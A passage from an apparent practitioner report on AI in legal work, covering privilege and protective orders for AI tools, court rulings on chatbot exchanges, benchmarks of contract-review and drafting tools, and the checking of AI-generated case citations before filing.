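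Rule 502(d) is much safer. It lets a federal court order that disclosure connected with the case waives nothing, however careless the party was, and the order also binds other federal and state courts. If a second dairy company later sues Brandt over the same trailers, it can't argue that the mistake in Norvale's case destroyed the privilege. A private agreement between Brandt and Norvale would not bind that second company. An order that protects only "inadvertent" production may still leave the parties arguing about how careful the party was. Under England's simpler rule, a party that inspects a privileged document disclosed by mistake needs the court's permission to use it.

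A&O Shearman's *Legal Privilege In The Age Of AI* (2026) warns that waiver may extend to everything on the same subject. For disclosures in federal proceedings, Rule 502(a) allows this only if the waiver was intentional and fairness requires considering the other documents too, so an accidental production shouldn't open up the rest of Brandt's legal advice.

The order can't make Norvale's lawyers forget what they have read. If they have also put the document into an AI tool, deleting their own copy may not be enough. Bloomberg Government's *Tips for Drafting Protective Orders for AI & Discovery* (2026) warns that using public AI tools on discovery material could make clawback impossible.

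### Client documents inside the tool

Brandt's lawyers take a similar risk when they load their client's files into a tool. They need to know where the software runs, how long the provider keeps the files and whether it trains models on them. A provider that promises not to train on documents can still store them for weeks, during which they could be hacked or subpoenaed. According to Relativity's documentation, the Microsoft service behind aiR retains no document data, and nobody uses the submissions for training. ComplexDiscovery sensibly advises checking such statements against the contract.

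A firm can also run a model on its own machines, so that no outside provider receives the documents. For this reason, Larooij and Graus chose a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. The firm then has to secure the machines itself, and may have to accept a weaker model.

The other side's documents usually come with a protective order, which restricts what the recipient may do with confidential material. Judges have begun adding AI clauses to these orders. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), another employment case, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado rejected both sides' drafts and wrote a new clause. It bars anyone from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the contract prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model, and from sharing them with third parties except where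 the service depends on it. The contract must also let the user have the material deleted on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms.

Braswell acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, putting people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She therefore strongly cautioned the parties against marking too much material confidential. The order in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* is broader. Smith (2026) reports in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* that it keeps all discovery material in the case out of "open-loop" tools, roughly those that may retain or reuse what users enter. Smith was writing for Everlaw, which sells eDiscovery software.

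A party can break a protective order's limits on AI use without uploading anything. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb in Kansas, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex desktop program access to the folder. The protective order required anyone who intended to "submit" confidential material to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards in writing first, which he had not done. On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike his AI-assisted filings.

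The ruling makes sense because a program that reads a confidential report exposes its contents no matter where the file is stored. It also means a lawyer at Brandt's firm could breach an order just by letting a desktop assistant search the case folder.

The certification is harder to comply with. Tillman had to certify that he could delete everything from the tool. He replied that he couldn't vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems, and few customers could. Braswell's clause is more workable because it requires a contractual right to deletion, which a party can at least show a judge.

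### Whether exchanges with an AI system are protected

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether people could withhold their chatbot exchanges from the opposing party.

In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation, Heppner had used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to prepare reports on his possible defence. Federal agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers said he had created the documents to talk to counsel, but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

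Rakoff (2026) gave his written reasons in *United States v. Heppner* a week later. Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, so he could not reasonably expect confidentiality. He had also not been seeking legal advice from a lawyer when he wrote the prompts, and sending the results to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in advice from his own lawyers, he had waived the privilege in that information by sharing it. The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

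In Michigan, Judge Patti refused to order Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. He held that the material was protected as her work product, and that she could lose this protection only by disclosing it to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons". He had already found the request too late, however, so his reasoning about AI was an alternative ground for refusing it.

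The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. They disagree over whether material that a party prepares alone can be work product at all. Patti relied on work product and did not hold that talking to ChatGPT is like talking to a lawyer. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because no lawyer had prepared or requested the documents, and did not decide whether sharing work product with an AI company would waive its protection.

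In *Morgan*, Braswell sided with Patti, but ordered the plaintiff to name any AI tool he had used on confidential material. She distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, while the civil rule expressly protects documents prepared by a party. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery* takes this to limit *Heppner*'s reach. That may be too optimistic, because Rakoff expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision that protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction. Braswell's stronger distinction is that someone without a lawyer has to be both party and advocate, so there is no lawyer to direct the work.

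Later state rulings take the same approach. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court refused to enforce a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a Massachusetts case, a businessman who had a lawyer got his partner to run a default notice through ChatGPT without consulting that lawyer. The court held that the results were not work product, according to National Law Review's *Powerful Tool, but Not an Attorney*. All these are trial-level decisions, and an appeal court could rule differently.

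Brandt has lawyers, so its employees are closer to Heppner's position than to Warner's. If an engineer pastes the company's legal advice into a personal chatbot account and asks whether the March email proves that Brandt knew about the fault, Brandt may well have to produce the exchange. Norvale needs to prove that Brandt knew, and Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) notes that lawyers have already quoted company AI chats in court as evidence of knowledge.

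Rakoff did suggest that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had told Heppner to use it. Mondaq's overview says he also left room for secure business accounts, but the opinion doesn't expressly mention them. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* reasonably predicts a different result on confidentiality where the contract protects users' inputs, though such a contract would answer only one of Rakoff's objections. Brandt's employees would be much safer using an approved tool at their lawyers' direction.

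English law also distinguishes public tools from closed ones. According to Legal 500's *Is Legal Advice Developed By Or With An AI System Legally Privileged* (2026), the Upper Tribunal held in *Munir* that putting information into an "open-source" AI tool places it in the public domain and waives privilege. The tribunal presumably meant a public chatbot, because open-source software can run on a firm's own computer without disclosing anything. Even for a chatbot, "public domain" seems too strong, because a provider that stores a prompt has not published it. Braswell thought it highly unlikely that an opponent would see a prompt without legal process.

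### Experts' prompts and the case for keeping records

Expert witnesses must disclose the basis of their opinions, so their AI use raises a different problem. In *Villanueva*, a Nevada case about alleged police misconduct, an expert had used ChatGPT to research and draft his report. According to National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book*, the court ordered the plaintiff to produce the AI's summaries of earlier cases, partly so the defendants could check for invented citations. The court protected the expert's prompts and draft text.

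In November 2026, a Connecticut district judge in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon* upheld a magistrate judge's May order that an expert's team disclose its prompts. The expert, historian Naomi Oreskes, had used GPT-4o as "a sieve" to pick out relevant documents. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the court treated the prompts as part of the basis for her opinions because they determined which documents she reviewed. That fairly distinguishes the case from *Villanueva*. If Brandt's refrigeration expert reads only the 500 maintenance records that a model selected, Norvale can't judge the expert's conclusions without knowing how the model chose those records.

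The foundation had told its opponent that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, so it may be unable to comply fully. This is a drawback of deleting everything to protect confidentiality. Federal prosecutors may raise the same issue with companies they investigate. A Justice Department memo of 3 December tells them to ask whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did, and to ask it to justify any arrangement under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo creates no new legal duty to keep records. Brandt can protect confidentiality and still have a record by having the provider retain nothing while its own lawyers log the prompts, the model version and the results.

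## Reviewing and negotiating contracts

Brandt still has to buy compressors while its lawyers deal with Norvale's claim. The new supplier's draft contract is ninety pages long, and a lawyer could read all of it in a day or so, which would be impossible with 500,000 emails. A contract-review tool therefore saves time mainly by letting the lawyer skip pages, and any problem it misses on those pages goes into the signed contract.

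### From playbook to redline

With a typical tool, the review goes roughly like this:

1. The legal department writes the playbook. Each entry gives a preferred term, a fallback and a limit. Brandt prefers to pay suppliers after 60 days, for example, will accept 45 and refuses anything shorter.
2. The software splits the supplier's draft into clauses, keeping track of the definitions and schedules they depend on.
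3. It extracts the main terms, such as dates, prices and liability limits, ideally with the passage each one came from.
4. It compares the draft with each playbook entry.
5. It flags terms that depart from the playbook and required terms that it can't find.
6. It proposes a redline for each problem.
7. A lawyer accepts, changes or rejects each redline and returns the draft. The supplier answers with redlines of its own, and the comparison starts again.

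A vague playbook makes the later steps unreliable. If an entry requires only that liability be "reasonable", the software has nothing definite to compare with a $5 million cap.

AI models are fairly good at finding terms in contracts. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding 26 kinds of term in 24 public contracts that lawyers had already labelled. The models found 86% to 90% of the labelled terms, and 69% to 81% of their answers were correct. The researchers work for the software company Onit, whose own model came first by a small margin. Onit chose contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 terms, so the test is a poor guide to contracts where many terms are missing.

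Comparing a contract with the playbook is harder. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), another vendor benchmark, compared the company's product with general-purpose models on 21 contract requirements. The product checked the requirements one at a time, while the general-purpose models received the whole contract and all the requirements at once. A language model compared the reviews and ranked LegalOn first.

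According to LegalOn, the general models tended to find the right topic but miss details, such as a numerical limit or the second of two conditions. If Brandt's playbook requires 90 days' notice of price rises and a 3% limit on each rise, such a model might pass a clause that contains only the notice period. But LegalOn's product runs on the same underlying models, so much of its advantage may come from asking separate questions, which any user could do. The company published how often the judge preferred its reviews but did not publish error rates for either side.

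### Single deals, acquisitions and automatic approval

Lawyers reviewing signed contracts for an acquisition don't know the deals behind them and can't change the terms, unlike a lawyer negotiating a single draft. Suppose a larger manufacturer wants to buy Brandt and needs to know what Brandt has promised in 1,000 signed contracts. The manufacturer's lawyers can use what they find to argue for a lower price. Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* argues that AI can now compare clauses across whole portfolios cheaply enough for everyday use.

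Suppose 50 of the 1,000 contracts contain an uncapped indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses without limit. The tool flags 100 contracts, including 45 of those 50.

| | Uncapped indemnity | No uncapped indemnity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90%, which is better than most of the results below. A lawyer who reads only the flagged contracts rejects the 55 false alarms and confirms the 45 real indemnities, but misses the five that the tool didn't flag.

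The lawyer could also read a random 100 of the other 900 contracts. The chance that this sample contains none of the five is about (8/9)⁵, or 55%. A sample of 400 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the five, but on average it would contain only about two.

It would probably be better to search the 900 contracts for words such as "indemnify" and "hold harmless" and read only those clauses. At two minutes a contract, that would take 30 hours at most. The lawyer would find most ordinary indemnities this way, but could miss one with unusual wording, or one with a cap that another clause removes. The buyer's lawyers should also read the largest contracts in full, because a single uncapped indemnity to a supermarket chain could matter more than the other four together.

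Some companies go further and let software approve agreements that pass every playbook check, so lawyers see only those that fail. In the example, that would mean signing 900 contracts unread, including five with uncapped indemnities. Missing an indemnity when reviewing an acquisition leaves the buyer unaware of an existing liability, whereas approving a new contract that contains one creates the liability. Automatic approval therefore makes most sense for agreements in which even a bad mistake would do little harm, such as a standard confidentiality agreement for visitors to Brandt's factory.

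### Common errors in contract review

Brandt's playbook requires the supplier to report any safety defect within five days of discovering it. The draft contract has four pages on testing and returns but doesn't include this duty. If the tool mistakes the returns procedure for the reporting duty, it will mark the requirement as met, and the lawyer will see only that result.

There is some evidence that models are worse at recognising what a contract leaves out than what it says. In one test in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models read 30 non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and decided whether each one supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was right in 91% of the cases where the agreement supported the statement, but in only 60% of the 182 cases where the agreement did not mention it. Larger models may well do better.

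A later clause can undo a liability cap. Clause 14.2 reads, "Neither party's total liability shall exceed $5 million." Clause 31.4, many pages later, reads, "Notwithstanding clause 14.2, the Buyer shall indemnify the Supplier against all claims arising from the use of the Products in refrigerated trailers." Brandt, the Buyer, makes refrigerated trailers, so the cap hardly protects it. A tool that compares only clause 14.2 with the playbook will mark the cap as acceptable.

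In NormBench, a test built from laws and company policies, Chen, Li and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a model applies a general rule but leaves out its exceptions without saying so. Smaller open models also have trouble with plain contradictions. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), ten of them found between 13% and 56% of the cases where an NDA contradicted a given statement, and fewer than a third of the contradictions they reported were real.

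Flagging every exception isn't a good solution, because contracts contain many deliberate ones. *ContraVis* (2026) tested a contradiction finder with three participants and concluded that future versions should better distinguish real conflicts from exceptions and limits on a clause's scope. Clause 31.4 is a deliberate exception, so Brandt's lawyer needs a warning about its effect on the cap, not a report that the drafter made a mistake.

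The contract defines "Products" as the compressors in Schedule 1, but the warranty uses the undefined term "Goods" instead: "The Supplier warrants that the Goods will be free from defects for 36 months." The supplier's lawyer probably copied the sentence from an older contract. A court would probably decide that "Goods" means the compressors, but Brandt might have to pay for a lawsuit to establish that.

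Editing a contract can break its cross-references. Suppose clause 12 reads, "If delivery is more than 30 days late, the Buyer may terminate under clause 18.3," but a clause inserted later has moved the termination right to 19.3, and 18.3 now lists the addresses for notices. Ordinary software can check that clause 18.3 exists, but noticing that it is the wrong clause requires some understanding of what clauses 12 and 18.3 say.

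Formal logic can help with mistakes of this general kind. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a checker called ContractCheck. The researchers planted five inconsistencies in a 21-page agreement for the sale of a company, including one that meant no compensation could be paid, and the checker could detect all five. Because they chose the errors, the test shows that the method works on suitable errors but not how many real ones it would catch. Language models need less preparation but are less dependable. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2026), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues found that the models often missed subtle errors in contracts and had even more trouble explaining the legal problem.

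A redline can be legally sound but commercially wrong. Suppose the supplier offers payment after 30 days. Brandt's playbook sets a minimum of 45, so the tool changes the number and tidies up a dozen minor clauses as well. But only this supplier can deliver before summer, the season in which Brandt's existing compressors have already failed once, and another customer is ready to sign. A lawyer who knows this would accept 30 days and use the negotiation to remove clause 31.4. The tool can't make that judgment unless someone gives it the deadline, and even with the facts, current models seem to be poor at choosing which terms to contest.

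### Finding drafting errors

Lawyers call the last check for drafting errors before signature "scrubbing". *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is the first benchmark for it. Nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice went through 44 commercial contracts, marking the errors already there and adding others. The resulting 3,014 items fall into nine categories. Half are defined terms for the model to list, and the rest are errors, including 689 capitalised terms that the contract never defines and 130 references to the wrong party.

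The model receives a contract and one category at a time, and must return every item in that category with its location. The main score averages recall across the nine categories, so a category with few items counts as much as one with hundreds. The researchers chose recall because a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

The published scores vary. The conference abstract of *ContractScrub* says that only one model scored above 60%, while the August 2026 version says that one reached 75%. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model developed by Thomson Reuters, gives 65.4% for GPT-5.4, 61.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 56.3% for the company's own model. Several people worked on both papers, so this is partly a vendor benchmark, although Thomson Reuters' model did not score highest. Even at 75%, the best model missed about a quarter of the items in an average category.

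The scoring may make the tools look less useful than they are. It counts each repetition separately, so a model that reports an undefined term once when it appears six times gets credit for one item out of six, although a lawyer would need only one warning to fix all six. But the benchmark also gives the model a list of what to look for, one category at a time, and the model might do worse if a less careful user just asked it to "check this contract for mistakes".

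### Negotiating

RedlineBench (2026) tests whether a model can pick which contract terms are worth contesting. Crosby, a law firm built around AI, made it with micro1, which supplies expert-written training data to AI developers. It covers three simulated software deals between a start-up and larger customers, each with four rounds of redlines. The model gets the current draft, a description of the deal and its own side's playbook, and edits the Word file. Attorneys wrote pass-or-fail criteria based on their own redlines, and three language models voted on whether each edit met them.

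| | Overall score | First-round score | Redlines per task | Characters per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | not scored | not scored | 29.5 | 101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 27.0 | 510 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 21.6 | 318 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 15.1 | 518 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 10.8 | 464 |

Every model scored lowest in the first round, when it had a clean draft and had to decide for itself what to change. Scores rose to between 50% and 59% in later rounds, after the other side's edits had shown what was in dispute. A fair criticism of the later rounds is that the criteria only measure agreement with particular attorneys' tastes. That criticism applies less to the low first-round scores, because the attorneys agreed with each other most in that round.

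The models also accepted too many of the other side's edits. Each model accepted 80% to 99% of the edits the attorneys thought it should accept, but pushed back on only 6% to 50% of those they thought it should resist. The gap was widest in the scenario where the models were told they must win the deal, but it also appeared in the other two. This kind of error is dangerous for Brandt because if the supplier deletes the 3% limit on price rises and the tool accepts the deletion, the lawyer may think the point is settled.

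The models also made longer edits than the attorneys, often replacing most of a paragraph where an attorney would change a few words. The supplier's lawyer and Brandt's then both have to compare the old and new paragraphs word by word, because the rewrite may have changed something that nobody wanted to change. One remedy is to use separate models for finding problems and for fixing them. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) recommends this because models that are good at one job may not be good at the other.

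RedlineBench doesn't include a score for a second attorney judged by the first one's criteria, so it's hard to know how bad 50% is. An experienced lawyer might score well below 100%. Newer models than these four are available. micro1 has an interest in finding weaknesses that more training data could fix, though the measurements of edit length don't depend on anyone's judgment.

### Drafting

In September 2025, the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers who had ten years' experience on average. The group took 30 drafting tasks from practising lawyers and assessed 450 drafts using automated scoring and expert reviewers. According to the legal news site LawNext, the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%. The averages were 57% for the tools and 56.7% for the lawyers.

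The best tool produced reliable drafts for 22 of the 30 tasks (73.3%), and the best lawyer for 21 (70%). The 95% confidence interval for 22 out of 30 is roughly 56% to 86%. If every tool did every task, the lawyers wrote only 60 of the 450 drafts, or two per task. The study is therefore decent evidence that good tools and experienced lawyers were about equally reliable at short drafting jobs, but it provides almost no evidence about which was better. Specialist software did not help much either. HumanSignal, which evaluated the platforms for the study, gives an average of 57.6% for legal tools and 58.3% for general ones.

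The lawyers and the AI tools made different mistakes. One lawyer wrote 9% where the instructions called for a 10% penalty, a mistake none of the tools made. But only a lawyer copied the full company details from a screenshot. In high-risk tasks, legal AI tools added an explicit warning to 83% of drafts and general tools to 55%, while the lawyers added none. These figures may overstate the tools' advantage, since a lawyer might raise the risk in conversation instead of in the draft. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds.

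Shin (October 2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, tested a small open model on reviewing and drafting contracts, using examples published by the Japanese government. For review, the model received one clause and had to identify its risks for the client. It covered 24.0% of the points on a hidden checklist taken from the official commentary. For drafting, it received a list of agreed terms and wrote the whole contract, scoring 82.9% for including those terms correctly.

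These scores use different scales, so they don't show that the model drafts three times as well as it reviews. The model was also given a list of everything to include when drafting, but had to think of the points itself when reviewing. There were only six drafting tasks, compared with 93 review tasks. The difference in scores is still relevant to a lawyer who wants a tool to spot unexpected risks, because that work is closer to the review task.

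On one trademark clause, Shin's model listed missing royalties, an unclear term and other standard complaints. It missed the main risk, that misuse by the licensee could let anyone apply to cancel the trademark. A busy lawyer could easily mistake that review for a thorough one. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, caught the risk. It scored 47.5% on review and 97.8% on drafting, but these scores may be too high because it also wrote the checklists from the commentary and graded the answers.

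Small models also write incomplete clauses that look finished. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models draft 8,869 clauses. A panel of three models, one of which had also drafted some of the clauses, rated 23% as problematic or potentially unenforceable. People checked about a tenth of the ratings. A common fault was a liability cap with no exceptions for fraud or breaches of confidentiality. Whether that is a fault can depend on the client. Brandt, as the buyer, would want the exceptions, while its supplier might be happy to leave some out.

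### What lawyers miss

Two older vendor studies, now mainly of historical interest, emphasized claims that AI outperformed lawyers. In 2018, LawGeex's software averaged 94% accuracy on five NDAs, compared with 85% for 20 American lawyers, although the best lawyers did better than the software, according to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. Onit's *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) gave models a list of checks to apply to each contract. The models took seconds and cut the cost by 99%, Law360 reported.

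The legal AI company Harvey has published a more useful comparison of the mistakes that lawyers and AI models make. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than 4,000 contract questions, on which Harvey's tool and transactional lawyers had similar overall scores. The lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping buyer and seller or missing a phrase that changed a clause's meaning. The models' mistakes were more predictable. For instance, when given a side letter without the main agreement it referred to, the models sometimes made plausible guesses about what the agreement contained.

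Harvey says that lawyers using its tool did at least 5% better than lawyers or the tool alone, but supporting this claim requires a controlled experiment of the kind discussed later. Harvey's own staff decided the correct answer whenever the lawyers' and the tool's answers differed, but checked only a sample of matching answers. A mistake made by both the lawyers and the tool could therefore have been counted as correct.

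Signed contracts provide another human baseline. Carolino (2026) reports in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* that Spellbook, which sells AI contract software, analysed more than 3,000 contracts that 520 organisations had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two decades. Spellbook found drafting problems in 60% of them. Most were minor, but Spellbook classed 2.5% as high-risk, meaning that they changed the agreement significantly to at least one party's disadvantage. These were mostly in provisions on payment, liability and disputes.

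The 60% figure comes from a vendor whose product is meant to fix such errors. Carolino doesn't say whether lawyers confirmed the errors, and a tool with the precision of those in Onit's test would report many false ones. It's also unclear whether the 2.5% is a share of the contracts or of the errors. But even if half the findings were wrong, nearly a third of these contracts would contain a drafting problem, although the companies that signed them could afford good lawyers. Comparing ContractScrub's 75% with a perfect lawyer would therefore set too high a standard. Spellbook's claim that more care or more lawyers won't improve review goes too far, however, because Spellbook tested neither.

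### Why contract errors rarely come to light

When a lawyer cites an invented case in court, the opponent or the judge may look it up within weeks. No court checks an ordinary commercial contract when the parties sign it, and the other side's lawyers have no reason to point out a mistake that helps their client.

Some errors still show up quickly. If the contract lets the supplier raise prices at will, Brandt's accounts department will notice the first increase. But clause 31.4 has no effect until someone makes a claim about a trailer, and the broken cross-reference does no harm as long as the compressors arrive on time. Most clauses about liability, termination and disputes are like this, and the parties may perform the contract for ten years without anyone rereading those clauses.

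Even when a bad clause causes a loss, the legal department may not learn much from it. The parties may settle privately, and the lawyer who reviewed the draft may have left by then. It can also be hard to tell an oversight from a concession. If the file shows only that Brandt accepted clause 31.4, a new lawyer might reasonably assume that it did so in return for a lower price.

The tool's benefits are obvious from the first week. Brandt's legal department can count the hours the tool saves and the contracts it finishes, but has no count of the clauses it missed. The department could easily keep using a tool with poor recall for years and consider it a success. It could misjudge a careless lawyer in the same way, which may help explain why so many filed contracts contain errors.

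The acquisition example shows how long this can last. Suppose each of the five missed indemnities has a 2% chance of leading to a claim in any year. The chance of no claim in the first five years is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. If there were no claims, Brandt's new owner would probably conclude that the review had found everything. To find the missed indemnities sooner, it would have to pay a lawyer to read contracts that the tool had already cleared.

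## Checking AI-assisted research and drafts before filing

Suppose Brandt's lawyers use AI to draft a brief arguing that the contract caps Norvale's damages at $1 million. Unlike most contract errors, an invented case in that brief would probably be discovered quickly, because Norvale's lawyers and the judge can look it up. In the Law Society Gazette, Joanna Goodman quotes David Howorth of the contract-software company Avvoka, who points out that a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't". A judge who finds an invented case will often say so in a public ruling.

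This is why most documented failures of lawyers' review come from court filings, although filings are only a small part of what lawyers write.

### Four checks on each citation

Suppose the draft cites *Alder v. Crane*, a case made up for this example, for the rule that a company "knows" of a defect only when one of its managers does. This would help Brandt a great deal, because the March email went from one engineer to another. Before filing, a lawyer needs to check four things:

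1. **The case exists.** The lawyer looks up the volume and page number in a legal database and confirms that the name, court and date match. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a Pennsylvania brief whose reference number belonged to a different case. Finding the name mentioned somewhere isn't enough, because real rulings now discuss invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) looks at how research databases represent them.
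2. **The quotation is exact.** The words should appear in the decision, on the cited page.
3. **The case supports the point.** The lawyer reads enough to see whether the court adopted the rule or was only describing one side's argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that the authority must also fit the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. A ruling on criminal fraud in another state may say little about Brandt's contract.
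4. **The case is still good law.** A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, will usually show whether one has overturned it. The best-known citators require a subscription. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free CourtListener database, is still building its own, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

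The third check, whether the cited cases support the argument, takes most of the time. If looking up a case takes one minute and reading it carefully takes ten, a lawyer can search a 60-citation brief for invented cases in an hour, but needs another ten hours to read the real ones.

A brief can pass all four checks and still harm the client. Hicks cites research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Checking citations also won't reveal a case that the draft left out. Brandt's lawyers would have to search separately for decisions that reject the *Alder* rule, because Norvale's lawyers will look for them too.

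### Real cases, misread

A chatbot without access to a database produces citations by predicting likely text, and legal citations have such a regular format that a false one looks just like a real one. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives lawyers more to check.

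Retrieval-augmented tools search a collection of real decisions before they write, so their links nearly always lead to a real case. But the search finds text that resembles the question, and a paragraph describing the losing side's argument may resemble it just as closely as the court's answer does. A decision that overturns an old rule is also likely to discuss that rule at length, so the search may well return the decision as support for it.

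*Hallucination‐Free*, the Stanford and Yale study that reported the 17% to 33% error range mentioned earlier, contains examples of both. Westlaw's tool reported that an appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected that argument. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

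They tested the tools between March and May 2024 on 202 questions and graded the answers by hand.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | False or wrongly sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

These results are now dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé, which the study didn't cover.

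### Newer tests of research tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the most recent independent test of the two big providers, Westlaw and Lexis. The researchers tested the providers' tools for comparing laws across states on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to every question.

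Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but found only 29% of the laws. A lawyer would find it much harder to notice the laws that Lexis+ AI missed than Westlaw's wrong "yes" answers.

These scores may be too low. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. Their answer key, compiled by government lawyers, also had gaps. Correcting the key raised the score of the researchers' own tool from 83% to 92%, but they didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools. The questions were about statutes, so the test doesn't measure how often either product now misreads a case.

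Vals AI published a more favourable result in October 2025. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three specialist tools and ChatGPT scored within four points of each other and outperformed lawyers doing the research themselves. The test had 200 questions on American law, but the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The lawyers' lower scores still show that they make research mistakes without AI.

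Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight laboratory systems on European data protection law and a French-language civil code. With the best system, between 8% and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the subject. With the worst, nearly half did. Yet only 1% to 2% of the best system's individual claims were unsupported. Its answers on data protection contained about 18 claims each, so even a low error rate per claim spoiled one answer in five. (Some of the figures for outright contradictions are higher than those for all unsupported claims, which the definitions shouldn't allow, so the exact percentages need some caution.)

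Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions with a false premise. Brandt's lawyers would be asking such a question if they typed "Which cases hold that only a manager's knowledge counts?" when no court had held that. The evidence is mixed, because the commercial tools in *Hallucination‐Free* did best on such questions. Asking "Whose knowledge counts as the company's?" avoids the problem and is just as easy.

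### Three rounds of AI review

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to National Law Review (2026), he said he had found cases through an internet search, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself.

Repeated reviews add much protection only if they fail independently. If each of the three reviews had independently caught 80% of the invented cases, only one in 125 would have survived, so the lawyer would have had to start with about 1,750 to end up with 14. Either the reviews didn't include checking whether the cases existed, or each one repeated the same mistake.

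Looking up ten of the 60 cases at random in a legal database would have taken a few minutes and given a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14 invented ones. The defendant's lawyer had access to research tools through a bar library, but he answered the court's demand for an explanation with another false citation, then submitted a proposed reply brief containing one more invented case. In February 2026, Judge Failla struck out the defendant's submissions and entered a default judgment against it because of its lawyer's conduct.

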